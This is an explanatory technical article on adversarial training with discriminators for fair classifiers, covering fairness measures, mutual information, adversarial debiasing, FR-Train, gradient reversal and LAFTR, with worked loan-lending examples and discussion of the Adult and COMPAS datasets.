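# Adversarial training with discriminators for fair and robust classifiers

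## Group fairness, corrupted data and discriminators

Adversarial training with a discriminator is a machine-learning technique for making a classifier treat different groups of people more alike. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The discriminator is a second network that is trained to predict a person's group from what the classifier computes about them. The classifier learns to remove information about the group from what it computes, so that the discriminator can't predict it.

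The usual example is a lender that trains a classifier on its past loans and lets it decide new applications. Each loan record holds some facts about the borrower (income, occupation, postcode) and a label for whether the borrower repaid. Past lending and wages may have differed between men and women for unfair reasons, and a classifier that fits the records well will reproduce the difference. Some labels may also be false, because a clerk recorded a repaid loan as a default or somebody tampered with the records. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) addresses both unfairness and false labels by adding another discriminator, which compares the training data with a small clean set.

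### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Deleting the sensitive attribute A, the group membership (such as sex or race) on which the decision should not depend, does not make a classifier fair, because other columns predict A. Occupation, working hours and first name all help predict sex, so a classifier can recover much of the deleted information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such traces "redundant encodings".

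The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem long before machine learning, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, when it ruled against an employer that selected staff by intelligence test and high school diploma. Neither requirement mentioned race, but both correlated with it. The ruling led to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory because of its results. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) start from this case and propose testing how well A can be predicted from the remaining columns. If even a good predictor does little better than chance, a decision rule that uses only those columns can favour one group only slightly. They add that a better predictor makes the test more sensitive, which is a fair argument for using a neural network.

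### The fairness measures, on one table

Suppose the lender tries its classifier on 200 old loans whose outcomes it already knows. Write Y for the recorded outcome (1 for repaid) and Ŷ for the classifier's prediction (1 for approve). With invented counts:

| | Repaid (Y = 1) | of whom approved | Defaulted (Y = 0) | of whom approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 45 | 40 | 15 | 60 |
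| 100 women | 40 | 30 | 60 | 6 | 36 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% for men and 40% for women.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman). The classifier approves 60% of the men and 36% of the women, so it violates demographic parity. The disparate impact ratio (DI) is the lower group's positive-prediction rate divided by the higher group's. Here it is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6, and parity would be 1. Feldman and colleagues set the threshold for concern at 0.8, generalizing from the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Roh and colleagues use "disparate impact" as a name for demographic parity itself and report the ratio.

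"Disparate impact" (DI) is a poor name for this ratio, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, because no ratio can settle the legal question. A court needs a suitable reference population, gives more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and then considers whether business necessity justifies the practice. The paper also points out that the ratio changes when one counts refusals instead of approvals. If a lender approves 1% of women and 2% of men, its DI is 0.5 for approvals and 0.99 for refusals.

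Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In the table, the classifier approves 45/60 = 75% of the men who repay and 30/40 = 75% of the women who repay, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The classifier approves 15/40 = 37.5% of the men who default but only 6/60 = 10% of the women who default, so it violates equalized odds as well as demographic parity.

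The same counts illustrate their complaint against demographic parity. The lender could reach parity by approving 24 more women, but only 10 of the women it refused would have repaid, so at least 14 of the 24 would default. A classifier that approved exactly the 60 men and 40 women who repay would have a DI of 0.67 and violate demographic parity, even though a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds.

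But equalized odds has its own weakness when labels are unreliable, because it is computed from Y. Suppose a clerk recorded 10 loans as defaults when the approved women had in fact repaid them. The women's measured true positive rate drops from 75% to 20/30 = 67%, and equal opportunity appears to fail even though the classifier's decisions have not changed. DI stays at 0.6 because it does not depend on Y.

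### Entropy and mutual information

Training by gradient descent needs unfairness in the form of a quantity to push down, and mutual information supplies one. It builds on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable is:

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where the sum runs over the groups a. With equal numbers of men and women H(A) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With 90 men to every 10 women it falls to 0.47 bits, since "man" is then nearly always the right guess. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats.) The conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once one knows the classifier's decision, and the mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

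I(A; Ŷ) = H(A) − H(A | Ŷ).

The mutual information between A and Ŷ is zero exactly when the two are independent, which for a yes-or-no decision is demographic parity. Equalized odds means that the mutual information is zero among the people who repaid and, separately, among those who defaulted.

In the table, men make up 60 of the 96 approved applicants and 40 of the 104 refused ones. Once the decision is known, 0.958 bits of uncertainty about sex remain, so the mutual information is 0.042 bits. This looks small next to the approval gap of 24 percentage points. Someone who guessed "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal would be right 124 times out of 200, compared with 100 expected by chance. A discriminator that takes predictions as input performs the same task of guessing sex from the decisions.

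A classifier can have a poor DI even when its decisions carry little information about the protected attribute. The earlier lender, which approves 1% of women and 2% of men from equal numbers of applicants, has a DI of 0.5, worse than the 0.6 in the table. Yet its decisions carry only about 0.001 bits of information about sex, so a discriminator has almost nothing to detect. Feldman and colleagues' theorem linking DI to the predictability of A has a similar limit, since it becomes vacuous as the disadvantaged group's approval rate approaches zero.

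### "Robust" and "adversarial training"

In machine learning, "robust" has three unrelated meanings. A classifier may be robust to corrupted training data, such as the mislabelled loans, meaning that it learns roughly what it would have learned from correct records. It may be robust to inputs that someone alters at test time, as when an applicant changes a stated income just enough to turn a refusal into an approval. Or it may be robust to data from a new population, as when a lender with only city customers opens a branch in a rural area.

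FR-Train deals with corrupted training data. Roh and colleagues call such data "poisoned", whether it is noisy, subjective or malicious. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (Whang, Tae and colleagues, 2021) describes how poisoned data can spread when someone publishes a bad dataset, a web crawler collects it, and an unsuspecting developer trains on it. The basic attack is label flipping, which changes some labels to the wrong value. Protection against poisoning in this sense does not guarantee protection against the applicant with the adjusted income.

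"Adversarial training" is also ambiguous. In much of the security literature, it means training a classifier on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, so that it learns to resist such inputs. In the fairness literature, it usually means training against a discriminator, which many papers call "the adversary". In a paper on poisoning, "the adversary" may instead be the person who corrupted the data. FR-Train is adversarial training against discriminators and has no step that alters inputs.

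### Where the two-network game comes from

The game began as a way to generate images and other data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trained a generator, which turns random noise into samples, against a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between updating D to raise E[log D(real)] + E[log(1 − D(generated))] and updating the generator to lower it. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which generated samples have the same distribution as real ones and D outputs 1/2 everywhere. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) applied the game to domain adaptation, where a network has labels for one kind of data, such as film reviews, but must work on another, such as book reviews. The discriminator tries to tell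 from the network's internal features which domain an example came from, and the network is trained to make it fail. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015), which traces the basic idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, replaced the domain with the sensitive attribute. Edwards and Storkey argue that this should yield fair decisions because a decision rule that approves men more often than women is itself a crude detector of sex, so if the best available detector fails on the features, every decision rule built on them must approve men and women at close to equal rates. The argument holds only if the decision rule belongs to the class of detectors that the discriminator searches.

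### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Researchers have tested fair classifiers on a small number of datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 118 uses of the Adult dataset and 81 of COMPAS. German Credit came third with 35, many of them in studies of sex discrimination, even though a coding error makes it impossible to recover the applicants' sex. More recently, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS in its sample, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) names the same three datasets as the usual test beds.

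The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, with 14 attributes each, including age, sex and race. The label is whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. That prediction has no obvious use, and *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found a worse problem with the threshold. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The large majority of women and Black people in the data therefore have a negative label, and a classifier can do well on them by predicting "no". A standard logistic regression is right for 92.7% of the women and 91.4% of the Black people, against 85% overall, even though classifiers often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

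Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with actual incomes and moved the threshold. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a threshold near $25,000, roughly the median, than with one near $50,000. So a method that achieves parity on Adult with little loss of accuracy may do so partly because of the cutoff. They also published larger replacement datasets from newer census surveys, covering employment, health insurance, commuting and other outcomes besides income.

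COMPAS takes its name from a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica assembled records of people whom the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, in order to check the scores for racial bias. The version that most researchers use has 7,214 people, and its label is whether police arrested the person again within two years. (The positive label is the bad outcome here, unlike in the loan example, so a higher positive rate is a disadvantage.)

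ProPublica's COMPAS data contain a processing error. Among people it could not follow for two years, ProPublica left out only those with no new arrest, so the data include 998 too many repeat offenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, removed them, and the two-year recidivism rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The COMPAS score's false positive rate did not change, and its false negative rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the mistake affects comparisons of error rates much less than anything that depends on the base rate.

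No such correction is available for the label itself. It records arrests rather than offences, and who gets arrested depends partly on where the police patrol. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the resulting errors correlate with race, and they criticize studies that treat the recorded labels as ground truth and then add their own corruption. This criticism applies to any experiment that flips COMPAS labels and scores the classifier against the originals. Such an experiment usefully measures how well a method recovers the original records, but those records already contain errors.

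*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) makes it clearer how much the choice of dataset matters. It tests seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from 44 datasets. No method consistently ranked first. The method that trains against a discriminator tended to rank well, but it often lost much predictive performance, and its rank varied considerably across combinations.

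## A discriminator that reads the predictions

The simplest place to attach a discriminator is the classifier's output. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) does this. Later papers call its method adversarial debiasing, and FR-Train builds on it. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) had already described nearly the same design for particle physics, where the discriminator is trained to predict an uncertain property of the experiment instead of a person's group.

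### One training step

Suppose the lender trains on a small batch of loan records. For each applicant, the classifier computes a probability of repayment, and a loss L_P measures how badly these probabilities fit the recorded outcomes. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log(the probability given to the true answer). The discriminator receives only the classifier's probability and outputs its own probability that the applicant is a man. Its loss L_A is also cross-entropy, with the applicant's value of A as the true answer.

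During training, Ŷ is a probability rather than a yes-or-no decision. A hard decision would give the classifier nothing to learn from, because a tiny change in its weights almost never changes an approval to a refusal. *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to Fairlearn's open-source implementation, also requires networks that output raw scores.

Both networks now adjust their weights. The gradient of a loss (written ∇) is the direction in which it rises fastest, so a network lowers its loss by moving the opposite way. The discriminator does exactly that with L_A. The classifier moves against a combination of three terms, with all gradients taken over the classifier's own weights:

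∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

The first term is ordinary learning from the labels. The middle term is the projection, the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting it removes the part of ordinary learning that would also change the discriminator's loss. The last term pushes the classifier to raise the discriminator's loss, and α sets how strongly.

A classifier with two weights shows why the projection matters. Let ∇L_P = (3, 2), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the weights move against (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2). This lowers L_P but also lowers L_A, which helps the discriminator despite the α term. The projection of (3, 2) onto (1, 0) is (3, 0). Subtracting it as well makes the weights move against (3, 2) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), which raises L_A and still lowers L_P, though only a tenth as fast.

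Zhang and colleagues note that with the projection but no α term, nothing would push the classifier to increase the discriminator's loss, and the randomness of small batches would probably lead it to reduce that loss anyway. The projection also removes the component along ∇L_A whichever way it points, so the classifier loses the benefit when fitting the labels would also confuse the discriminator.

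Roh and colleagues left the projection out of FR-Train because it made training less stable in their experiments. FR-Train instead uses plain gradient descent on L_P − αL_A, the objective that Louppe and colleagues used. The discriminator takes several steps for each step of the classifier, three or five in FR-Train, so that the classifier always trains against a discriminator near its best.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two inputs, the protected attribute A (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement u that averages one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. After training for demographic parity, the weights were about 0.6 for u and −0.6 for A. Since u − A has the same distribution in both groups, the classifier had learned to subtract the group difference from the measurement. Deleting A from the inputs would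 have left that difference in u. But the trained classifier gives two people with the same u different scores if they belong to different groups, so a lender that may not use sex in its decisions couldn't adopt it.

### From demographic parity to equalized odds

The discriminator's inputs determine which fairness measure the classifier learns to satisfy. If the discriminator receives only the prediction Ŷ, the classifier can defeat it only by making Ŷ independent of the protected attribute A, which is demographic parity. If it also receives the true label Y, the classifier is trained toward equalized odds. Training the discriminator only on people who repaid targets equal opportunity.

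Giving the discriminator more information changes the constraint on the classifier rather than simply tightening it. The perfect classifier from the earlier example approves exactly the 60 men and 40 women who repay. A discriminator that reads only the decisions can guess sex correctly 60% of the time, so training will push the classifier away from its perfect decisions. A discriminator that also receives Y can guess just as well from Y alone. Ŷ adds no information, so training doesn't push the classifier to change. With this discriminator, training pushes the classifier only when it treats men and women with the same outcome differently.

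More recent methods reuse this discriminator. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) applies it to the corrected output of an existing model, again adding Y to its input for equalized odds. A is needed only during training, so the lender doesn't have to ask new applicants for it.

### The convergence guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that if training converges, the resulting classifier is fair. The first part of the proof assumes that L_A is smooth, convex in the discriminator's weights (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is the lowest point) and concave in the classifier's weights (an upside-down bowl). It also assumes that some setting of the classifier's weights gives everyone the same output, that some setting of the discriminator's weights does as well as possible while ignoring Ŷ, and that both networks converge. Then the discriminator ends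 up gaining nothing from Ŷ. If it could still gain, or if the classifier could still hurt it by moving towards a constant output, that network's weights would keep changing.

If the best possible discriminator still has a loss of H(A), the loss of someone who knows only the size of each group, then Ŷ must be independent of A, which is demographic parity. Any dependence would let the discriminator do better. For equalized odds, the benchmark is H(A | Y), the loss of someone who knows the true outcome but not the prediction.

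The paper says in a footnote that the assumptions are "not satisfied in most use cases involving neural networks". A plain logistic regression discriminator meets the convexity condition, but concavity in the classifier's weights is much harder to achieve. The assumption that training converges is also a strong one. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, point out that nobody had guaranteed convergence for adversarial debiasing on small random batches, because there is no straightforward way to estimate the fairness gradient from a batch without bias. They replaced mutual information with a related measure that is never smaller and is zero in the same cases. The discriminator then reduces to a single matrix, and they could prove convergence to an approximate solution for batches of any size.

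Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only fairness, not accuracy. If a classifier gives everyone the negative label, no discriminator can use its predictions to infer group membership. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) got this result in *InfoFair* when they ran adversarial debiasing on Adult, COMPAS and a Dutch census dataset. Their selection procedure favored it, though, because they kept whichever trained model had the smallest group differences on held-out data, and no model can have smaller differences than a constant one.

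### Results on the Adult dataset

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues sought equalized odds between men and women on the Adult dataset. The classifier was a logistic regression, which makes this a mild test of a method meant for neural networks. The discriminator, which was nearly as simple, sharpened the classifier's probability by a learnable factor, so that the probability could approach 0 or 1, and combined the result with Y.

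The first attempts got stuck in local minima and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. It helped to increase α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps and shrink the classifier's step size in proportion to one over that number. This increased the discriminator's influence relative to that of the labels, while the steps became small enough to prevent divergence. The paper still describes the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

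With these settings, accuracy on the test set fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. (Predicting a low income for everyone would score 76.4%.) The rates by sex were as follows, with the last row worked out from the published counts:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
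| Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The gaps between the sexes nearly closed, and neither remaining difference is statistically significant. This is limited evidence of equality because the test set contains only 590 women with high incomes, so even a false negative gap of four percentage points would not have been significant. The comparison also uses only one run with the discriminator and one without.

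The classifier closed the gap in false negative rates by missing 222 more high-earning men, while the number of high-earning women it recognized barely changed, from 325 to 327 of 590. It closed the gap in false positive rates mostly by wrongly predicting a high income for 193 more women, and partly by making 164 fewer such mistakes about men. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. If the prediction decided who gets a loan, some women who would default would now get one, more of the men who would repay would be refused, and the women who would repay would fare about as before.

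Equalized odds did not produce demographic parity either. The DI rose from 0.32 to 0.54 but stayed far below 0.8, because about 30% of the men in the test set have high incomes, compared with only 11% of the women.

Fairlearn's worked examples, which aim for parity on the same dataset, show roughly how much tuning matters. With default settings, the classifier predicted a high income for 2% of women and 52% of men. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* uses the growing α and shrinking steps, and stops training early once the results look good. Its rates are 6.8% for women and 10.2% for men, at an accuracy of 80.6%. The difference is small, at 3.3 points, but the ratio of the two rates is still low, with a DI of 0.67. A nearly identical script in Fairlearn's user guide ends up predicting a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men, a gap in the opposite direction.

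### What the discriminator's score measures

The first theorem in FR-Train connects this game to mutual information. Write D_a(ŷ) for the probability that the discriminator assigns to group a when it sees the prediction ŷ. For each ŷ these probabilities add up to 1. Then

I(A; Ŷ) = max over D of { Σ P(a) E[log D_a(Ŷ) | A = a] } + H(A),

where the sum runs over the groups. The expression in braces is the discriminator's score, the average log-probability it gives to the true group, and it equals −L_A. The theorem says that the best discriminator's score plus the entropy of A is the mutual information between A and Ŷ.

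The proof is short. Take one value ŷ. Its contribution to the score is Σ P(a, ŷ) log D_a(ŷ), and the task is to choose the D_a(ŷ) that maximize it while adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one group to another must make no difference, so P(a, ŷ) / D_a(ŷ) has the same value for every group. Since the D_a(ŷ) add up to 1, that value is P(ŷ), and therefore

D_a(ŷ) = P(a, ŷ) / P(ŷ) = P(a | ŷ).

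For each prediction ŷ, the best discriminator outputs each group's true share among the people who received ŷ. Its score is Σ P(a, ŷ) log P(a | ŷ) over all groups and predictions, which is −H(A | Ŷ) by definition. Adding H(A) gives the mutual information I(A; Ŷ) between group and prediction.

H(A) depends on who applies, not on the classifier, so a classifier that lowers the best discriminator's score lowers the mutual information by the same amount. Louppe and colleagues had already shown that the best discriminator's loss is the conditional entropy, and Zhang and colleagues had used this fact in their guarantee. Roh and colleagues expressed the result as a formula for mutual information, which they could reuse for the discriminator that detects corrupted data.

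### A worked example

Roh and colleagues illustrate unfairness with five men and five women, of whom a classifier approves 80% and 40%. The groups are equal, so H(A) is 1 bit. Out of every 120 approvals in a larger population with these rates, 80 go to men, and the best discriminator therefore answers "man" with probability 80/120 = 0.67 after an approval. After a refusal it answers "man" with probability 20/80 = 0.25. Its score is the sum of the last column:

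| Case | Share of applicants | Probability given to the true group | log₂ of that | Share × log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, approved | 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.58 | −0.234 |
| Woman, approved | 0.2 | 0.33 | −1.58 | −0.317 |
| Man, refused | 0.1 | 0.25 | −2.00 | −0.200 |
| Woman, refused | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.42 | −0.125 |

The total is −0.875, and adding 1 bit gives a mutual information of about 0.125 bits.

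A worse discriminator gives a lower sum of score and entropy. One that answers 0.6 after an approval and 0.4 after a refusal is underconfident, and the sum is only 0.088 bits. One that answers 0.9 and 0.1 is overconfident and gets −0.10 bits, which is worse than the zero it would get by always answering 0.5. Kang and colleagues give the exact relation, in which the mutual information equals the entropy plus the score plus a shortfall. The shortfall measures how far the discriminator's answers are from the true shares and is never negative.

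In real training, the score is therefore only a lower bound. The classifier can lower the score by becoming fairer or by encoding the remaining information in a form this discriminator fails to detect. Kang and colleagues add a component that estimates the shortfall, and note that without it their method would be adversarial debiasing.

Mutual information also limits the approval gap. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that a low value forces a small gap for any decision rule that uses only the variable in question. For two groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap to at most √(2I), with I in nats. Here 0.125 bits is 0.086 nats, which allows a gap of at most 42 percentage points, and the actual gap is 40. Because the limit depends on the square root of I, 0.01 bits still allows a gap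 of nearly 12 points.

The same relation makes the last few points of the gap hard to remove. Near parity, the mutual information shrinks with the square of the gap, so the discriminator's influence on the classifier weakens as the gap closes. If a small gap makes the classifier more accurate, any fixed α in the version without the projection will leave some of that gap. This may partly explain why a growing α helped.

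### The version for equalized odds

For equalized odds the discriminator also receives Y, and Roh and colleagues prove the matching formula:

I(A; Ŷ | Y) = max over D of { Σ P(y, a) E[log D_{a|y}(Ŷ) | Y = y, A = a] } + H(A | Y),

where the sum runs over outcomes and groups, and D_{a|y}(ŷ) is the probability given to group a when the prediction is ŷ and the true outcome is y. The proof is the same, carried out separately for each outcome. The left side is the average of the mutual information among people who repaid and among people who defaulted, weighted by their numbers. Restricting everything to Y = 1 gives equal opportunity.

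The lender in the earlier table satisfies equal opportunity, so its decisions carry no information about sex among the half of applicants who repaid. Among those who defaulted, it approved 15 of 40 men and 6 of 60 women. The best discriminator assigns "man" a probability of 0.71 after an approval in this group and 0.32 after a refusal, so the decisions carry 0.078 bits of information about sex there. The average over both halves is 0.039 bits. The perfect classifier scores zero on this measure, although its decisions carry 0.029 bits about sex when one ignores Y.

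These figures come from simple counts, without a discriminator. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers this way. It adds up the predicted probabilities by group within each batch, computes the mutual information from the totals and uses it directly as a penalty, partly to avoid the underestimates that come with a lower bound. The batches must be large enough to include people from every group. This is a serious alternative to a second network for a yes-or-no prediction and a few groups, but counting becomes impractical once the input is a vector of many continuous numbers, such as a network's hidden layer.

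## A discriminator that reads the hidden representation

A neural network's earlier layers turn a loan application into a list of numbers, the representation R, and its last layers compute the prediction from R. A discriminator can take R as its input instead of the prediction. This matters when somebody reuses R, for example if the lender trains a new classifier on it to predict late payments or sells it to an insurer. Adversarial debiasing constrains only the predictions of the classifier it trains, so a new classifier can still use whatever information R contains about the group.

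### Three networks and gradient reversal

An encoder f computes R from the applicant's record, a classifier g predicts Y from R, and a discriminator h predicts A from R. With the same losses L_P and L_A as before, the objective is

min over f and g, max over h: L_P − αL_A.

The discriminator raises this quantity by lowering its own loss. The classifier only lowers L_P, because the discriminator never receives its output. The encoder has to keep L_P low while raising L_A. Edwards and Storkey trained such a system by alternating updates between the discriminator and the rest of the model.

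Gradient reversal lets all three networks learn in a single ordinary training step. Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the loss at the output and passes its gradient back through the layers. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) put a layer between the encoder and the discriminator that passes R forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −α on the way back. The discriminator still learns to recognize the group, but the encoder learns to make that harder.

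Suppose that, for one applicant, slightly increasing one number in R would raise L_P at a rate of 0.3 and L_A at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary backpropagation would add the two rates, and the encoder would lower the number, reducing both losses. Ganin and colleagues warn that this would make the groups easier to tell apart. With reversal and α = 1, the encoder receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and raises the number instead, which increases the classifier's loss a little and the discriminator's loss more.

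The gradient reversal layer leaves its input unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −α. No real function does this, since a function that leaves its input unchanged has a slope of 1, so Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function". It is practical because any standard training software can run it. Inside the layer, α scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder, so the discriminator learns at full speed however small α is. In the updates that Ganin and colleagues give, however, α also scales the discriminator's steps, so a small α slows the discriminator too.

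*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies gradient reversal to a language model and describes avoiding alternating steps as an advantage. But alternation lets the discriminator take several steps for each step of its opponent, as in FR-Train. With one joint step per batch, the discriminator may not keep up with changes in the encoder.

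Gradient reversal is still widely used. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses it to train one encoder on biographies to support a hiring score while hiding gender. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) treats it as the typical adversarial method for speech, but adds that plain reversal acts equally on every moment of a recording, so it may do too little where cues to a speaker's group are concentrated.

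### LAFTR and its optional decoder

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) worked out what this arrangement guarantees to people who reuse R. Their method is known as LAFTR. They imagine a data owner who sells representations to vendors, who then build classifiers that the owner can't inspect. One vendor may care only about accuracy, while another may want to discriminate. During training, the classifier stands in for the first vendor and the discriminator for the second.

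LAFTR can add a decoder, a fourth network that tries to rebuild the original record from R. The full objective is

min over encoder, classifier and decoder, max over h: w_P L_P + w_X L_X + w_S S(h),

where L_X is the decoder's reconstruction error, S(h) is the discriminator's score (higher when it guesses better), and the three weights set the balance. Setting w_P or w_X to zero switches off the classifier or the decoder.

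The decoder helps R retain information that may be useful for tasks not yet known. Without it, Madras and colleagues write, the discriminator "will stamp out any information not relevant to the label". Training an encoder only to predict repayment does not reward it for keeping information that would help predict, say, insurance claims, and if that information also correlates with sex, the discriminator penalizes the encoder for keeping it. The decoder rewards the encoder for keeping such information. The decoder also receives A directly, so it can reconstruct the input without R containing A.

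### A score that gives each group equal weight

LAFTR's discriminator does not use cross-entropy. Code men as A = 0 and women as A = 1, and let h output its guess. For demographic parity the score is

S(h) = P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1,

which is the share of men it recognizes plus the share of women it recognizes, minus 1. A discriminator that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In actual training h outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the average absolute error within each group replaces the share of wrong guesses. For equalized odds the discriminator also receives Y, and the score is the sum of S among those who repaid and S among those who defaulted.

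Because the score averages within each group first, a small group counts as much as a large one. Cross-entropy averages over everybody, so the majority dominates it. Madras and colleagues show the effect with a representation that is a single bit:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| R = 1 | 3% | 2% |

Group 1 makes up 5% of the population. The discriminator with the lowest cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of 0.03 when R = 0 and 0.4 when R = 1. Both are below one half, so it always predicts group 0, and its score S is 0. Yet R separates the groups well. A lender that approved everyone with R = 1 would approve 2/5 = 40% of group 1 and 3/95 = 3% of group 0. A discriminator trained on S predicts group 1 whenever R = 1 and scores 0.97 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.37.

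The example overstates the failure somewhat, because the zero comes from rounding the probabilities to a guess. The encoder trains against the probabilities themselves, which still differ between R = 0 and R = 1. The mutual information between A and R is 0.046 bits here, so cross-entropy gives the encoder something to reduce, but the signal is weak. If the two groups were equally large and R behaved the same way within each, the mutual information would be 0.17 bits. The penalty for the same approval gap is therefore little more than a quarter as large when one group is this small.

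On the Adult dataset, Madras and colleagues froze the trained encoder and trained a new income classifier on its output with no fairness term. At small fairness gaps, the discriminator designed for a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy for that measure, and for demographic parity the group-averaged score beat cross-entropy. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which they attribute to unstable training. They acknowledge that absolute error can be hard to optimize by gradient descent, and leave open whether another loss would work better.

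### Why the best score bounds every classifier's gap

Take any yes-or-no classifier g that uses only R, and suppose it approves men at least as often as women. Its demographic parity gap is P(g = 1 | man) − P(g = 1 | woman). Now build a discriminator from it that guesses "man" after an approval and "woman" after a refusal. This discriminator recognizes exactly the men whom g approves and the women whom g refuses, so its score is

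P(g = 1 | man) + [1 − P(g = 1 | woman)] − 1,

which is the gap. (If g favours women, swap the guesses.) The best discriminator h* scores at least as high as this one. Therefore

S(h*) ≥ the demographic parity gap of g,

and since g could be any classifier on R, the bound holds for all of them at once.

The lender's earlier decisions illustrate the middle step. It approved 60% of men and 36% of women, so guessing "man" for every approval and "woman" for every denial correctly identifies 60% of the men and 64% of the women. The score is 0.60 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.24, which equals the approval gap.

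The bound is also tight, because if the lender approved applicants whenever h* guesses "man", its gap would be exactly S(h*). This number is called the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. A bound derived from mutual information is usually looser, allowing for more unfairness than any classifier could produce.

When S(h*) is zero, R has the same distribution in both groups, and *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves that any algorithm run on such a representation satisfies demographic parity. The paper also notes that replacing R with random noise trivially achieves this, so the guarantee has to come with evidence that R is still useful.

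The bound protects only against classifiers that the discriminator could represent, so a linear discriminator gives no assurance about a deep network that a vendor trains on R. The argument of Edwards and Storkey has the same limit, and Ganin and colleagues state the same condition for their method. Training may also fail to find the best discriminator. If the trained one scores 0.05, a stronger one might score 0.3, and a later classifier might have a gap that large.

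### A discriminator on the predictions acts as a penalty

The discriminator in the proof needs only the decisions of g, not R. Madras and colleagues worked out what follows when a discriminator receives only those decisions. It has four possible rules: always guess "man", always guess "woman", guess "man" only after approvals, or guess "woman" only after approvals. The first two score 0, and the other two score plus and minus the difference in approval rates. The best score is therefore the size of that difference, which is the demographic parity gap, and training against this discriminator amounts to adding the gap to the classifier's loss as a penalty. If the discriminator also receives Y, the penalty is the equalized odds gap. One could compute either penalty directly, without a second network.

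This equivalence assumes yes-or-no decisions, an ideal discriminator and LAFTR's score. A discriminator that receives a probability can detect more, such as men's predicted probabilities varying more than women's around the same average, but it still can't detect anything the classifier doesn't use.

Suppose R consists of two numbers: a measure of creditworthiness that has the same distribution in both groups, and the applicant's sex. The classifier gives the second number a weight of zero. Its decisions satisfy demographic parity, so a discriminator on the predictions scores 0 and no longer causes training to change R. But an insurer who buys R can use sex directly. A discriminator on R would score 1, and the encoder would have to remove the second number.

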